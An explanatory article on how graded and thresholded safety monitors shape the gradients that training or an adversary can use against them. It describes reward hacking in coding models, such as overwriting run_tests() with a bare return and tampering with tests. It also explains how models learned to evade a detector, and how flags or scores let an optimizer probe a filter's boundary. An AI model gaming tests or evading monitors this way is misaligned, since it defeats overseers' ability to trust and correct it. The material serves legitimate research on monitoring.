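# Smooth and Thresholded Monitors: What a Gradient Gives an Optimizer

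## Monitors, scores and the optimizers that respond to them

In AI safety, a monitor is any system that examines a model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activations and reports how suspect or how good they are. Some monitors give a score on a continuous scale, while others report only whether the behaviour crossed a line. Usually an optimizer responds to the result. This can be a training algorithm, a selection step, or a person trying to get past the monitor by trial and error. If a score changes a little when behaviour changes a little, the optimizer can tell which direction to move in, which it mostly can't do from a yes-or-no verdict.

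A language model being trained to write code receives a programming problem, writes a solution, and earns reward if the solution passes the tests. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built such a setting from LeetCode exercises, with a reward of 3.0 for passing every test and 0.5 for code that compiles. The prompt names run_tests() as the function that will check the solution. The model can therefore write its own run_tests(), which replaces the real one when the code runs, and if that function contains only a bare "return", any solution passes. This cheat earns the same reward as a correct answer and is much easier for Qwen3-4B, the small model in the experiment, which solved about 20% of the problems honestly before training.

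Trainers can add a monitor that scores each answer from 0 (an honest attempt) to 1 (a blatant cheat), and then lower the reward when the score is high. A graded penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the score, while a thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount whenever the score passes a cut-off.

Rewriting the tests is a case of reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. It also happens outside small experiments. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed one of its own coding models' attempts at real software repairs and found tampering with the tests in 3.69% of them and tampering with the surrounding evaluation code in 8.25%. The team had already closed several known loopholes, and the attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average. But in 4.32% of attempts the model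 looked for and found a ready-made solution, and these passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

### Where a score comes from

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property such as deception from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built one for much the same scenario, in which a coding model can fix its code or delete the test that exposes the bug. For every token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes, the probe takes the activations at two layers of the network, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then averages the eight highest token scores in the answer, so that a short burst of test-tampering in a long program still counts. The resulting score varies continuously with the activations.

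The meaning of a monitor's score depends on the examples used to train it. Jiang and colleagues trained some monitors only on cheats that had worked and others on all attempted cheats, including those that failed. On problems with editable tests, the first group ranked an attempted cheat above an honest answer to the same problem between 13% and 65% of the time, depending on the monitor's design. When trained on all attempts, the same designs did so at least 96% of the time.

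One of the two kinds of learned judge is a language model that reads an answer along with a description of misconduct and gives the answer a score. The judge used by Wong and colleagues returns a whole number from 0, for a straightforward attempt, to 10, for an answer that makes no genuine attempt at the task. These scores change in steps, and in their runs the scores clustered, so the training algorithm received the same score for many different answers.

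The other sort is a trained reward model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook also known as the RLHF Book, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and replace its usual output with a single number $r$, computed as a weighted sum of its final activations. They then train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 comes out as

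$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

This score is continuous, but only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding five to every score leaves each predicted preference the same. So a reward model has no built-in threshold between acceptable and bad, and anyone who wants one has to choose it.

The last kind of monitor is a program that checks answers, such as a test suite. It normally outputs pass or fail, although a developer can choose to count the tests passed. In a variant of the coding task, Wong and colleagues gave a reward of 3.0 times the fraction of tests passed, so the reward rose with each additional test passed. A developer can always reduce a score to pass or fail, but can't recover the score from a single pass-or-fail result.

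### From score to flag

A monitor turns a score into a verdict by comparing it with a threshold, and it flags the case if the score crosses that threshold. Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of bad cases that it flags.

Developers usually fix the first and accept whatever they get for the second. They collect answers known to be acceptable, score them all, and place the threshold so that a chosen share, often 5%, lies above it. Then they run the monitor on known bad answers and count how many it catches. Raising the threshold spares more honest answers and lets more cheats through. Wong and colleagues report this for one probe at three settings, each calibrated on the probe's own validation data and then measured on answers to the coding problems:

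| Threshold | False positive rate aimed for | False positive rate on coding answers | Recall on coding answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 0.48 | 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 0.29 | 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

Every row uses the same probe and the same scores. At the strict setting the probe misses seven cheats in eight, and at the loose one it flags two honest answers in five. The group trained and calibrated the probe on general examples of deception, and the calibration did not carry over to code. There, the false alarm rate was nearly twice the intended rate at the middle setting and four times the intended rate at the loose one. A better monitor reduces the trade-off between missed cheats and false alarms. One version in *HACKTRACE* was trained on the same kind of coding task and combines probe scores with simple features of the finished files. It caught 99% of shortcuts at a false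 positive rate of 1%.

A judge that scores in whole numbers allows only a few possible thresholds. One judge that Wong and colleagues tried, DeepSeek V4 Flash, could not reach the 5% target because its strictest threshold still flagged 11% of acceptable answers.

### What responds to the score

Gradient descent is the most direct optimizer. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. If every step from the weights to the monitor's score is a smooth calculation, trainers can compute exactly how a tiny change in each weight would change the score, then adjust all the weights together to lower it. This is called backpropagating through the monitor. It works with a probe, which is ordinary arithmetic on the model's activations, but not with a test suite, because the result of running a program has no derivative with respect to the weights.

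Most training against monitors uses the policy gradient instead, which asks for much less. The model produces an answer $a$ to a prompt $s$, something scores the answer, and the weights $\theta$ change according to

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer, and the gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely. The number $\Psi$ measures how good the answer was. A positive value makes the answer more likely, and a negative value makes it less likely. Lambert's derivation shows that the reward enters only as a multiplier and is never differentiated, so a yes-or-no verdict works as well as a score.

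In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the version that both Wong and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues used, $\Psi$ comes from a comparison. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose a group of four attempts, each with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and a graded penalty of twice the monitor's score. Two attempts are honest and have monitor scores of 0, so the one that passes earns 1 and the one that fails earns 0. The other two cheat and pass the tests with monitor scores of 0.9 and 0.6, so they earn −0.8 and −0.2. The mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.65, so the advantages are roughly 1.5 for the honest pass, 0 for the honest failure, −1.2 for the cheat with a score of 0.9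 and −0.3 for the cheat with a score of 0.6.

Only differences in reward within the group matter. If all the answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. *RePO* (2025) notes this limitation for tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. Coarse rewards produce such ties more often than fine ones.

Selecting among a model's outputs does not require a gradient from the monitor. *The Verification Horizon* reports an example from web design. A model wrote four candidates, an automated judge picked among them by clicking through each page in a live browser, and the model was then trained on the picks. Its score on a human-graded test rose from 78 to 84. An outsider trying to get a forbidden request past a filter has even less to work with, and can only submit a version, look at the response, change a few words and try again. How quickly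 this works depends a great deal on whether the filter returns a score or only a refusal.

Trainers often add a brake. The KL penalty is a charge for moving the model's output distribution away from that of a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before training:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

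The quantity $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ grows when the model $\pi_\theta$ favours answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ that the reference would rarely give, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this is penalized. The penalty restrains overoptimization, the decline in real quality that sets in when training pushes a reward model's score too far. It depends only on what the model writes, so a change in activations that leaves the outputs the same does not affect it. The penalty is becoming less common. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the 2026 training recipes without it, and gives as one reason that rewards from programs that check answers are much less prone to overoptimization.

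### The case for each

The slope of a penalty is how much it changes for a small change in behaviour. A graded penalty has a slope everywhere the score does. This lets a model improve by degrees, because an answer that tampers a little less is penalized a little less, even before any answer is clean. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the reward $R - \lambda\psi$, where $R$ is 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the probe's score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions were cheats. With $\lambda$ at 2 or 10, the figure fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. A separate language model labelled the cheats, so the drop was not measured only by the probe. The weight had to be large enough, because at $\lambda = 1$ or below, a cheat that the probe has fully detected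 still gets at least as much reward as an honest failure. At $\lambda = 0.5$, cheating stayed at 81%.

The slope leads towards lower scores, which don't always mean better behaviour. In the group of four above, training pushes the model away from the blatant cheat four times as hard as from the mild one, whether the mild one was closer to honest work or was the same cheat better disguised. Evasion is a change that lowers the monitor's score while the unwanted behaviour remains. Jiang and colleagues produced a clear example when they replaced the probe with a detector that works from the words in the submitted files. By step 240, cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. The cheats had mostly lost their comments, and 339 of 344 scored below 0.5. The probe, which played no part in that run, still flagged 96% of them. Both results come from graded penalties, so they show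 that a slope can lead to better behaviour or to evasion, but not that a threshold would have done better.

A thresholded penalty is the same for every response over the threshold. If the threshold in the same group is 0.5 and the fixed penalty is 2, both cheats earn −1, so the update doesn't favour the better-disguised one. *The Verification Horizon* offers some evidence that flags without scores can be enough to reduce cheating. Its monitor checks a model's actions for suspicious patterns, such as opening the published fix, and any match brings a penalty. Across three benchmarks, successes that matched a pattern fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, while successes without a match rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But the same monitor both set the penalty and counted the matches. Although the team kept adding patterns as new tricks turned up, a trick that no pattern covered would have counted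 as clean.

A thresholded monitor gives a model less information about how to cheat undetected, but it also fails to reward gradual improvement. If every answer in a group cheats and the monitor flags them all, they receive the same penalty, even if some cheat less than others. Wong and colleagues found that monitors that gave more signal suppressed more reward hacking, but models also evaded them more often. A threshold also creates an abrupt change in the penalty. With a cut-off of 0.48, an answer that scores 0.49 receives the full penalty and one that scores 0.47 receives no penalty, so the model has a strong incentive to move just below the cut-off but none to lower its score further.

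## What smooth and thresholded mean, and why a threshold still yields a gradient

"Smooth" can refer to four different properties of a monitor, and a monitor can have some of them without the others.

The simplest is a continuous report. The monitor outputs a number that can take any value in a range, as a probe usually does.

Another is an available derivative, meaning the optimizer can compute how the monitor's output would change after a tiny change in whatever the optimizer controls. This depends on access as well as on the monitor. For example, a trainer who holds a probe's weights can differentiate its score, but an outsider who receives the same score from a web service can't.

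Then there is bounded sensitivity, where a small change of input makes only a small change of score. The mathematical version is Lipschitz continuity. A monitor $m$ is Lipschitz continuous if some constant $L$ satisfies

$$|m(x) - m(y)| \le L \, d(x, y)$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$, where $d$ is the distance between them. The size of $L$ usually matters more than its existence. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, use the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x/T})$ as an illustration. It is continuous and differentiable for every positive $T$, but its steepest slope is $1/(4T)$. At $T = 0.001$ it climbs from 0.01 to 0.99 while $x$ moves by less than 0.01, which for most purposes makes it a threshold. Text adds a complication, because the smallest possible edit is one token. Any score with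 a limited range then satisfies the inequality for some $L$, and so does a yes-or-no flag. The useful question about text is how much of the scale a single edit can cover.

The last property is a graded consequence, where the reward or penalty varies with the degree of the behaviour. The developer chooses whether the consequence is graded, and it need not match the report. A thresholded penalty, for example, attaches a fixed consequence to a score that may be continuous.

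### Cases that separate the four

A judge that returns whole-number scores from 0 to 10 has neither a continuous report nor a useful derivative, and one edit might move its score by several points. But if the developer sets a penalty proportional to the score, the consequence is graded, with eleven levels. Steps like these can guide an optimizer well. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026) describes agents that learned to tune particle beams at CERN. Their penalty at each time step was constant within each band of error and smaller in bands closer to the target. They reached the optimum faster than agents with comparable continuous rewards. The team had tuned the number and position of the bands by experiment, so the result is evidence that steps can work, but only weak evidence that they work better in general.

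A hinge loss is the reverse case. The penalty $\max(0, s - \tau)$, where $s$ is the monitor's score and $\tau$ is a margin, is zero up to the margin and then rises in proportion to the excess. It is continuous, Lipschitz with $L = 1$, and differentiable everywhere except at the margin. But its derivative is zero below the margin, so an optimizer that backpropagates through the penalty gets no direction there.

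Ranking two answers shows which is better but not by how much. A training algorithm can also turn a continuous score into a ranking. In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make slide presentations, using a weighted average of six scores between 0 and 1 as the reward. They used GRPO with two attempts per prompt. In a group of two, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1 whatever the gap between the rewards. An attempt that scores 0.81 against 0.80 is therefore reinforced as strongly as one that scores 0.9 against 0.2.

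Suppose a monitor flags answers at random, with probability equal to the score, so that an answer with a score of 0.3 has a 30% chance of being flagged. Every report is yes or no and every flag brings the same penalty, but the average penalty over many samples is proportional to the score. A training algorithm that averages over thousands of answers gets the slope of a graded penalty with some extra noise, while a person who submits a single version learns very little. Whether a consequence is graded can therefore depend on how many times the optimizer samples it.

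The final case is a published threshold. If a developer releases a probe's weights together with a cut-off of 0.48, the official output is only a flag, with a fixed consequence. But anyone with a copy of the probe can compute the score, differentiate it, and lower it step by step before submitting anything. The threshold determines only how far they must lower the score.

### The argument that a threshold gives no gradient

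Practical guides to reinforcement learning often warn that pass-or-fail rewards leave an optimizer with nothing to follow. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook based on training runs that went wrong, puts it this way: "the gradient needs a slope, and binary rewards are flat." Written out for a monitor, the argument runs:

1. A thresholded penalty has only two values, so it is constant on each side of the threshold.
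2. The derivative of a constant is zero, so the penalty's derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist.
3. An optimizer can find out which way to move only from the derivative of the penalty with respect to the output.
4. So a thresholded penalty gives an optimizer no direction.

Premises 1 and 2 are ordinary calculus. The argument fails at premise 3, which is true of backpropagating through the monitor but false of the policy gradient. A language model samples its answers, and the policy gradient changes the probabilities of those answers. As the weights change gradually, so does the probability that the next answer scores above the threshold, even if no individual answer's score changes.

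In the handbook, Verma recommends pass-or-fail rewards for tasks where the model already succeeds sometimes, because a group with both passes and failures has a gradient. The flatness Verma warns about occurs when all the rewards in a group tie, and a larger or more varied sample can fix it.

Training against a flag can change a model's internal activations as well as its answers. Wong and colleagues penalized answers that a probe flagged and trained the model with the policy gradient, without differentiating the probe. The model first learned to write cheats that the probe already scored too low. Later its internal activations shifted as well. On average, the probe scored the trained model's activations 0.24 lower than the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.37.

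### Why the expected penalty has a slope

Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$, and let $f(y)$ be the penalty, equal to 1 if the monitor flags $y$ and 0 otherwise. The expected penalty is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, f(y).$$

The weights appear only in the probabilities. For any given answer, $f(y)$ is a fixed number, so the derivative passes it by:

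$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y f(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, f(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The middle step uses the rule $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. Statisticians call $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ the score function, which is unrelated to a monitor's score, so the result is called the score-function identity. The policy gradient estimates the average in this identity from sampled answers. Subtracting a constant from every penalty often reduces the noise considerably, and it leaves the expected result unchanged because the score function averages to zero. GRPO applies this principle when it subtracts the group mean.

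*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) explains that the penalty can be discontinuous in the output as long as the probabilities are continuous in the weights. This is why Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam could train a model on a reward that involved parsing web pages and calling another company's model as a judge. The trained model scored 33% higher than the untrained one.

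The identity can fail when the weights determine which outputs are possible. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example. Draw $x$ uniformly between 0 and $\theta$, and let the payoff be $x$. The expected payoff is $\theta/2$, so the true slope is $1/2$. The identity gives $-1/2$, which has the wrong sign, because it leaves out the new outputs that become possible as $\theta$ grows. Language models generally avoid this problem because they give every sequence of tokens a positive probability.

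Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with a pass-or-fail reward, several popular algorithms perform gradient ascent on some function of $p$, the probability that an answer passes. The function is $p$ itself for the plain policy gradient, close to $\log p$ for training only on the answers that pass, and close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for GRPO. For any single prompt, all these functions reach their maximum when every answer passes, but their gradients differ in size along the way.

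The reward is still flat across answers that pass. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a model that always repeats one valid answer earns as much as a model that spreads its probability over all of them. A KL penalty can make one of these distributions better than the others. In Dymetman's toy example, three of five possible answers are valid, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. As the KL penalty becomes very weak, the best distribution approaches 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps the original proportions and drops the invalid answers. Dymetman argues that a real model, which can't match that distribution exactly, tends to collapse onto a few valid answers when the penalty is weak. For the same reason that the reward is flat across passing answers, a thresholded penalty gives a model no reason to lower its score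 further once it is below the cut-off.

### A worked example

Suppose that the monitor's scores for a model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that training can shift the mean. The monitor penalizes every answer with a score above $\tau$ by 1. The expected penalty is the probability of exceeding the threshold,

$$P(s > \tau) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta - \tau}{\sigma}\right),$$

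where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its slope is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta - \tau}{\sigma}\right) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\theta - \tau}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve. The score-function identity gives the same result. For a normal distribution with density $p(s)$ the score function is $(s - \theta)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\int_\tau^\infty \frac{s - \theta}{\sigma^2}\, p(s)\, ds = p(\tau) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\theta - \tau}{\sigma}\right).$$

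The slope is therefore the density of answers right at the threshold. If training lowers every score by a tiny amount, the penalty changes only for answers that were just above the threshold.

A graded penalty equal to the score has an expected value of $\theta$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. The table compares the two, with a column for $\sigma = 0.1$:

| Mean score | Share of answers above threshold | Slope, thresholded penalty | The same with σ = 0.1 | Slope, graded penalty |
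|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ below threshold | 0.13% | 0.0044/σ | 0.044 | 1 |
| 2σ below | 2.3% | 0.054/σ | 0.54 | 1 |
| 1σ below | 16% | 0.24/σ | 2.4 | 1 |
| At threshold | 50% | 0.40/σ | 4.0 | 1 |
| 1σ above | 84% | 0.24/σ | 2.4 | 1 |
| 3σ above | 99.9% | 0.0044/σ | 0.044 | 1 |

When $\sigma$ is 0.1, the thresholded penalty is steeper than the graded one if the mean is within about 0.17 of the threshold, and shallower outside that range. The slope of the thresholded penalty integrates to 1 over all values of $\theta$, because the expected penalty rises from 0 to 1. A threshold therefore concentrates the gradient near the cut-off, more tightly when the model's scores vary less. Halving $\sigma$ doubles the peak and halves its width. The original argument that there is no slope is right only at $\sigma = 0$, when the model always produces the same score.

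Training can also change $\sigma$. If the mean is below the threshold, a narrower spread of scores means fewer flags, so the optimizer can lower the expected penalty by making the model more consistent, without lowering its average score. The expected graded penalty in this example depends only on the mean, so narrowing the spread doesn't reduce it.

The slope of the hinge loss in $\theta$ is the share of answers above the margin, which is 0.0013 at three standard deviations below the margin. The thresholded penalty with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a slope of 0.044 at the same point, so here the continuous hinge loss gives the optimizer a smaller gradient than the step does.

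GRPO partly evens out the slope because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when flags are rare. With the plain policy gradient, the slope at the threshold is 90 times the slope three standard deviations away. Under Davis and Recht's idealized formula, which assumes very large groups, the ratio falls to about 7. Their formula for finite groups gives a ratio of about 45 for groups of 16, the size Wong and colleagues used, if only the flag makes rewards differ.

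A slope can exist in theory and still be too small to find. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that only 21 of 6,000 answers earned any reward under a pass-or-fail scheme, while answers with rubric scores as high as 0.92 earned none. *Cliff Diving* (2022) plots how reward changes with a model's parameters in standard reinforcement learning environments, mostly games and simulated machines. The plots show large flat regions where rewards are sparse, and cliffs in most of the popular environments. The normal example predicts both features. Its slope is almost zero far from a threshold, and very large near the threshold if the model's behaviour varies little.

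### Exact and sampled gradients at a jump

An optimizer that can differentiate the outcome can estimate the slope either by differentiating each sample's outcome exactly and averaging the results, or by applying the score-function identity to the outcomes alone. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compared these two estimates in simulated robotics, where a collision or a slip can make the outcome jump.

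One of their examples is a step function with normally distributed noise added to the parameter. The expected outcome is the same curve as in the worked example, with a positive slope everywhere. But every sample lands on a flat part, where the exact derivative is zero, so the average of the exact derivatives is zero however many samples the optimizer takes. The variance is also zero, so the estimate looks reliable even though it is wrong. The sampled estimate doesn't have this bias, because it compares outcomes on the two sides of the jump.

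Replacing the step with a steep ramp helps less than one might expect. If the mean is at the middle of a ramp whose width is one hundredth of $\sigma$, about 0.4% of samples land on the ramp, and each of those has a derivative of $100/\sigma$. Averaging over enough samples gives the correct slope, but a batch of 100 misses the ramp entirely about two times in three, and then both the estimated slope and its apparent variance are zero. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. A trainer who replaced a probe's threshold with a very steep sigmoid in order to backpropagate through it would have the same problem. Backpropagating through the probe's underlying score would avoid it, but would also restore the slope that the threshold had removed.

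The sampled estimate is noisy. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) describes it as general and unbiased under suitable conditions, but prone to high variance. Suh and colleagues derive an upper bound on that variance, which grows with the number of time steps and the number of quantities under control. The bound does not depend on how steeply the outcome changes, so it is the same for a jump as for a gentle slope with the same range of outcomes.

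Estimating the gradient takes more samples when the event is rare. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) derives a variance proportional to $p(1-p)$ for a pass-or-fail reward, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, and describes training as long stretches without any signal, broken by outsized jumps. That variance is largest at $p = 1/2$, but the optimizer is affected by the noise relative to the slope, which is worst when one of the two verdicts is rare. In the worked example, after subtracting the mean penalty, one sample brings the typical error down to the size of the slope or less when the mean is at the threshold. When the mean is three standard deviations away, the same accuracy takes about 740 samples. With the graded penalty it takes two, wherever the mean is.

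In the robotics tests, the better gradient estimate depended on the task. When one simulated block pushed another through a soft spring, the optimizer learned faster with exact gradients. When the spring was 100 times stiffer, it learned faster with sampled ones. In another task, a ball had to strike a pivoting bar. With exact gradients, the optimizer adjusted the throw past the best point until the ball missed the bar, and it never recovered. With sampled gradients, it settled on a throw at a safe distance from the point where the ball would start to miss.

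Onoda and colleagues repeated these experiments and confirmed that exact gradients go wrong near jumps. They then tried standard simulated robots, with contacts 10 to 50 times stiffer than usual on two of the three tasks, and found that noise was the main obstacle and bias hardly mattered. Weighting the two estimates by their measured variance at each time step worked well without trying to detect jumps. Those robots earn most of their reward from quantities that change continuously, such as distance travelled. A thresholded penalty changes only at the jump, so the bare step is probably a closer model of it than the robots are. Exact differentiation of the flag would then give a gradient of zero. Sampling would work, but the number of samples needed would depend on how often the model's answers land on each side of the threshold.

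## What can be learned from a gradient, a score or a flag

How many samples an optimizer needs also depends on what it receives for each one. It may get the full derivative of the monitor's score, the score alone, only the flag, or no feedback at all. Theorists have largely worked out how many queries each level of access requires, where a query is one submission that gets a reply. Most of their results concern convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global one. A monitor's score for text is rarely so simple, so the results are a better guide to how the number of queries grows than to how many a particular monitor would require.

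### Estimating a slope from scores

If an optimizer controls $d$ quantities, the gradient consists of $d$ numbers, one for each. An optimizer that has the monitor's code can compute all of them efficiently. *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) cites a result from the early 1980s that computing the whole gradient takes at most four times as much work as computing the function once, however large $d$ is.

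An optimizer that sees only scores has to estimate the slope by trial. It picks a random direction $z$, moves a small distance $u$ along it, and compares the score $f$ before and after:

$$g = \frac{f(\theta + uz) - f(\theta)}{u}\, z.$$

The fraction is the slope along $z$ alone. The average of $g$ over many random directions is very close to the gradient, but any single $g$ is mostly noise, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the steepest one. For normally distributed $z$ and very small $u$, Nesterov shows that the average squared length of $g$ is up to $d + 4$ times that of the true gradient. The optimizer has to take smaller steps to compensate, and usually needs up to $d$ times as many as ordinary gradient descent.

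Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, proved that no method using only scores can, in general, match the speed of one using gradients. In their setting, each step draws a random sample and gives the optimizer two scores on it. For a search over $d$ quantities, the error after $k$ steps is of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ with scores and $\sqrt{1/k}$ with gradients, so the same accuracy takes $d$ times as many steps with scores. A search over 1,000 quantities that takes 100 steps with gradients would take about 100,000 with scores.

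Using the same sample twice helps because the noise largely cancels when the optimizer subtracts one score from the other. But a language model that judges answers may give a slightly different score each time. When each score has fresh noise, *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) shows that the number of queries grows with $d^2$. If the objective is smoother, high accuracy takes fewer queries, but the number still grows with $d^2$.

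Counting the quantities an optimizer controls can overstate Nesterov's factor. If the score depends on only $r$ directions, moving in the others doesn't change it, and the factor falls to about $r$.

### Comparisons without scores

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, found that learning only which of two submissions scored lower is almost as useful to an optimizer as seeing noisy scores. In their model, the chance of a right answer exceeds one half by at least the smaller of a fixed amount and $\mu\Delta^{\kappa-1}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, $\mu$ is a positive constant, and $\kappa$ determines how reliability changes as the gap shrinks. At $\kappa = 1$ the answers stay equally reliable however close the scores are. At $\kappa = 2$ the chance of a right answer approaches one half as the gap shrinks, as it does when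 the two scores being compared carry normally distributed noise.

Jamieson and colleagues' algorithm picks a coordinate at random, uses comparisons to narrow down its best value, then moves to another coordinate. It repeats each comparison until the majority answer is statistically clear. With $\kappa = 2$, the error after $T$ comparisons is at most of order $d\sqrt{d/T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{d/T}$, whether it uses comparisons or noisy scores.

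Noisy gradients give a much smaller error than noisy scores or comparisons, of order $1/T$. To cut the error to a tenth, an optimizer needs ten times as many noisy gradients, but a hundred times as many noisy scores or comparisons. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from giving up the gradient. Replacing scores with comparisons adds at most a further factor that depends on the dimension.

When the replies contain no errors, comparisons do better still. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) shows that for smooth convex functions, comparisons match exact scores up to logarithmic factors, except at the crudest accuracy targets. Comparisons can also be enough for some discrete problems. Suppose each of $n$ items has a fixed but unknown weight, and the optimizer must find the best subset from a list of permitted ones. According to *Combinatorial Optimization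 using Comparison Oracles* (2025), about $n^2$ comparisons provide enough information, whatever the list, although computing the answer from them may take exponential time.

Jamieson and colleagues rely on strong assumptions. Their function curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, and its gradient changes at a bounded rate. Their algorithm can query any point and compare any two points. A monitor with a fixed threshold does not let an optimizer compare every pair of points.

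### What a fixed threshold reveals

The algorithm needs to compare two scores, but a flag shows only which side of the cut-off a score is on. Flags reveal which of two scores is higher only if the cut-off lies between them, so the 2012 result does not carry over to a fixed cut-off.

If the score varies randomly between submissions, an optimizer can recover some of the comparisons, because the frequency of flags reflects the average score. This works only near the cut-off, where a thresholded penalty has a usable slope.

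Outside that special case, flags from a fixed threshold reveal the shape of the region the monitor accepts. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (2017) shows that, for a convex region with a known point well inside it, about $d \log d$ yes-or-no replies are enough to find a flat boundary with a given rejected point on one side and essentially the whole accepted region on the other. The survey *Quantum algorithms for optimizers* (2024) describes the classical link, due to Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver, between finding such boundaries and optimizing over the region. Flags alone can therefore be enough to find the most rewarding behaviour a monitor still accepts. But the answers a real monitor accepts may not form a convex region, and an optimizer needs at least one accepted example to start from.

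### Bits per flag

Counting bits gives a limit that does not depend on convexity. If a monitor flags a share $p$ of queries, each verdict carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses the same formula in an argument for training models on tasks that they pass about half the time, where a pass-or-fail reward is most informative. A reply with $N$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits.

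| Reply to one query | Most it can carry, in bits |
|---|---|
| Flag raised 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| Flag raised one time in eight | 0.54 |
| Flag raised half the time | 1 |
| Whole-number score from 0 to 10 | 3.5 |
| Score from 0 to 1 with five decimals | 16.6 |

With ten queries that each return only "flag" or "no flag", an optimizer can locate a boundary along a line to within a thousandth of the starting interval, because each well-placed query halves the remaining interval and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Twenty queries locate it to within a millionth. But this requires queries that the monitor flags about half the time. If the optimizer uses only queries with a 1% chance of being flagged, it needs at least 124 queries on average to get ten bits of information.

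A few bits per answer can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle of why training works when a language model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens and receive a single reward at the end, often just pass or fail. The number of answers is probably part of the explanation, since a run with 256 answers at each of 1,000 steps can return up to 256,000 bits. The flag also only has to supply a sign for the policy gradient, because the rest of the update comes from the model itself.

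### The Ladder mechanism

The best-proved case for coarse feedback comes from adaptive data analysis, which studies what goes wrong when people choose each new analysis based on earlier results from the same data. Machine-learning competitions are a typical example. The organizer keeps the correct labels for $n$ test examples secret, computes each submission's error rate on them, and posts the result on a leaderboard, which participants use to adjust their next submission. The leaderboard is in effect a monitor of quality, and the unwanted outcome is a submission that scores better on those $n$ examples but not on new ones.

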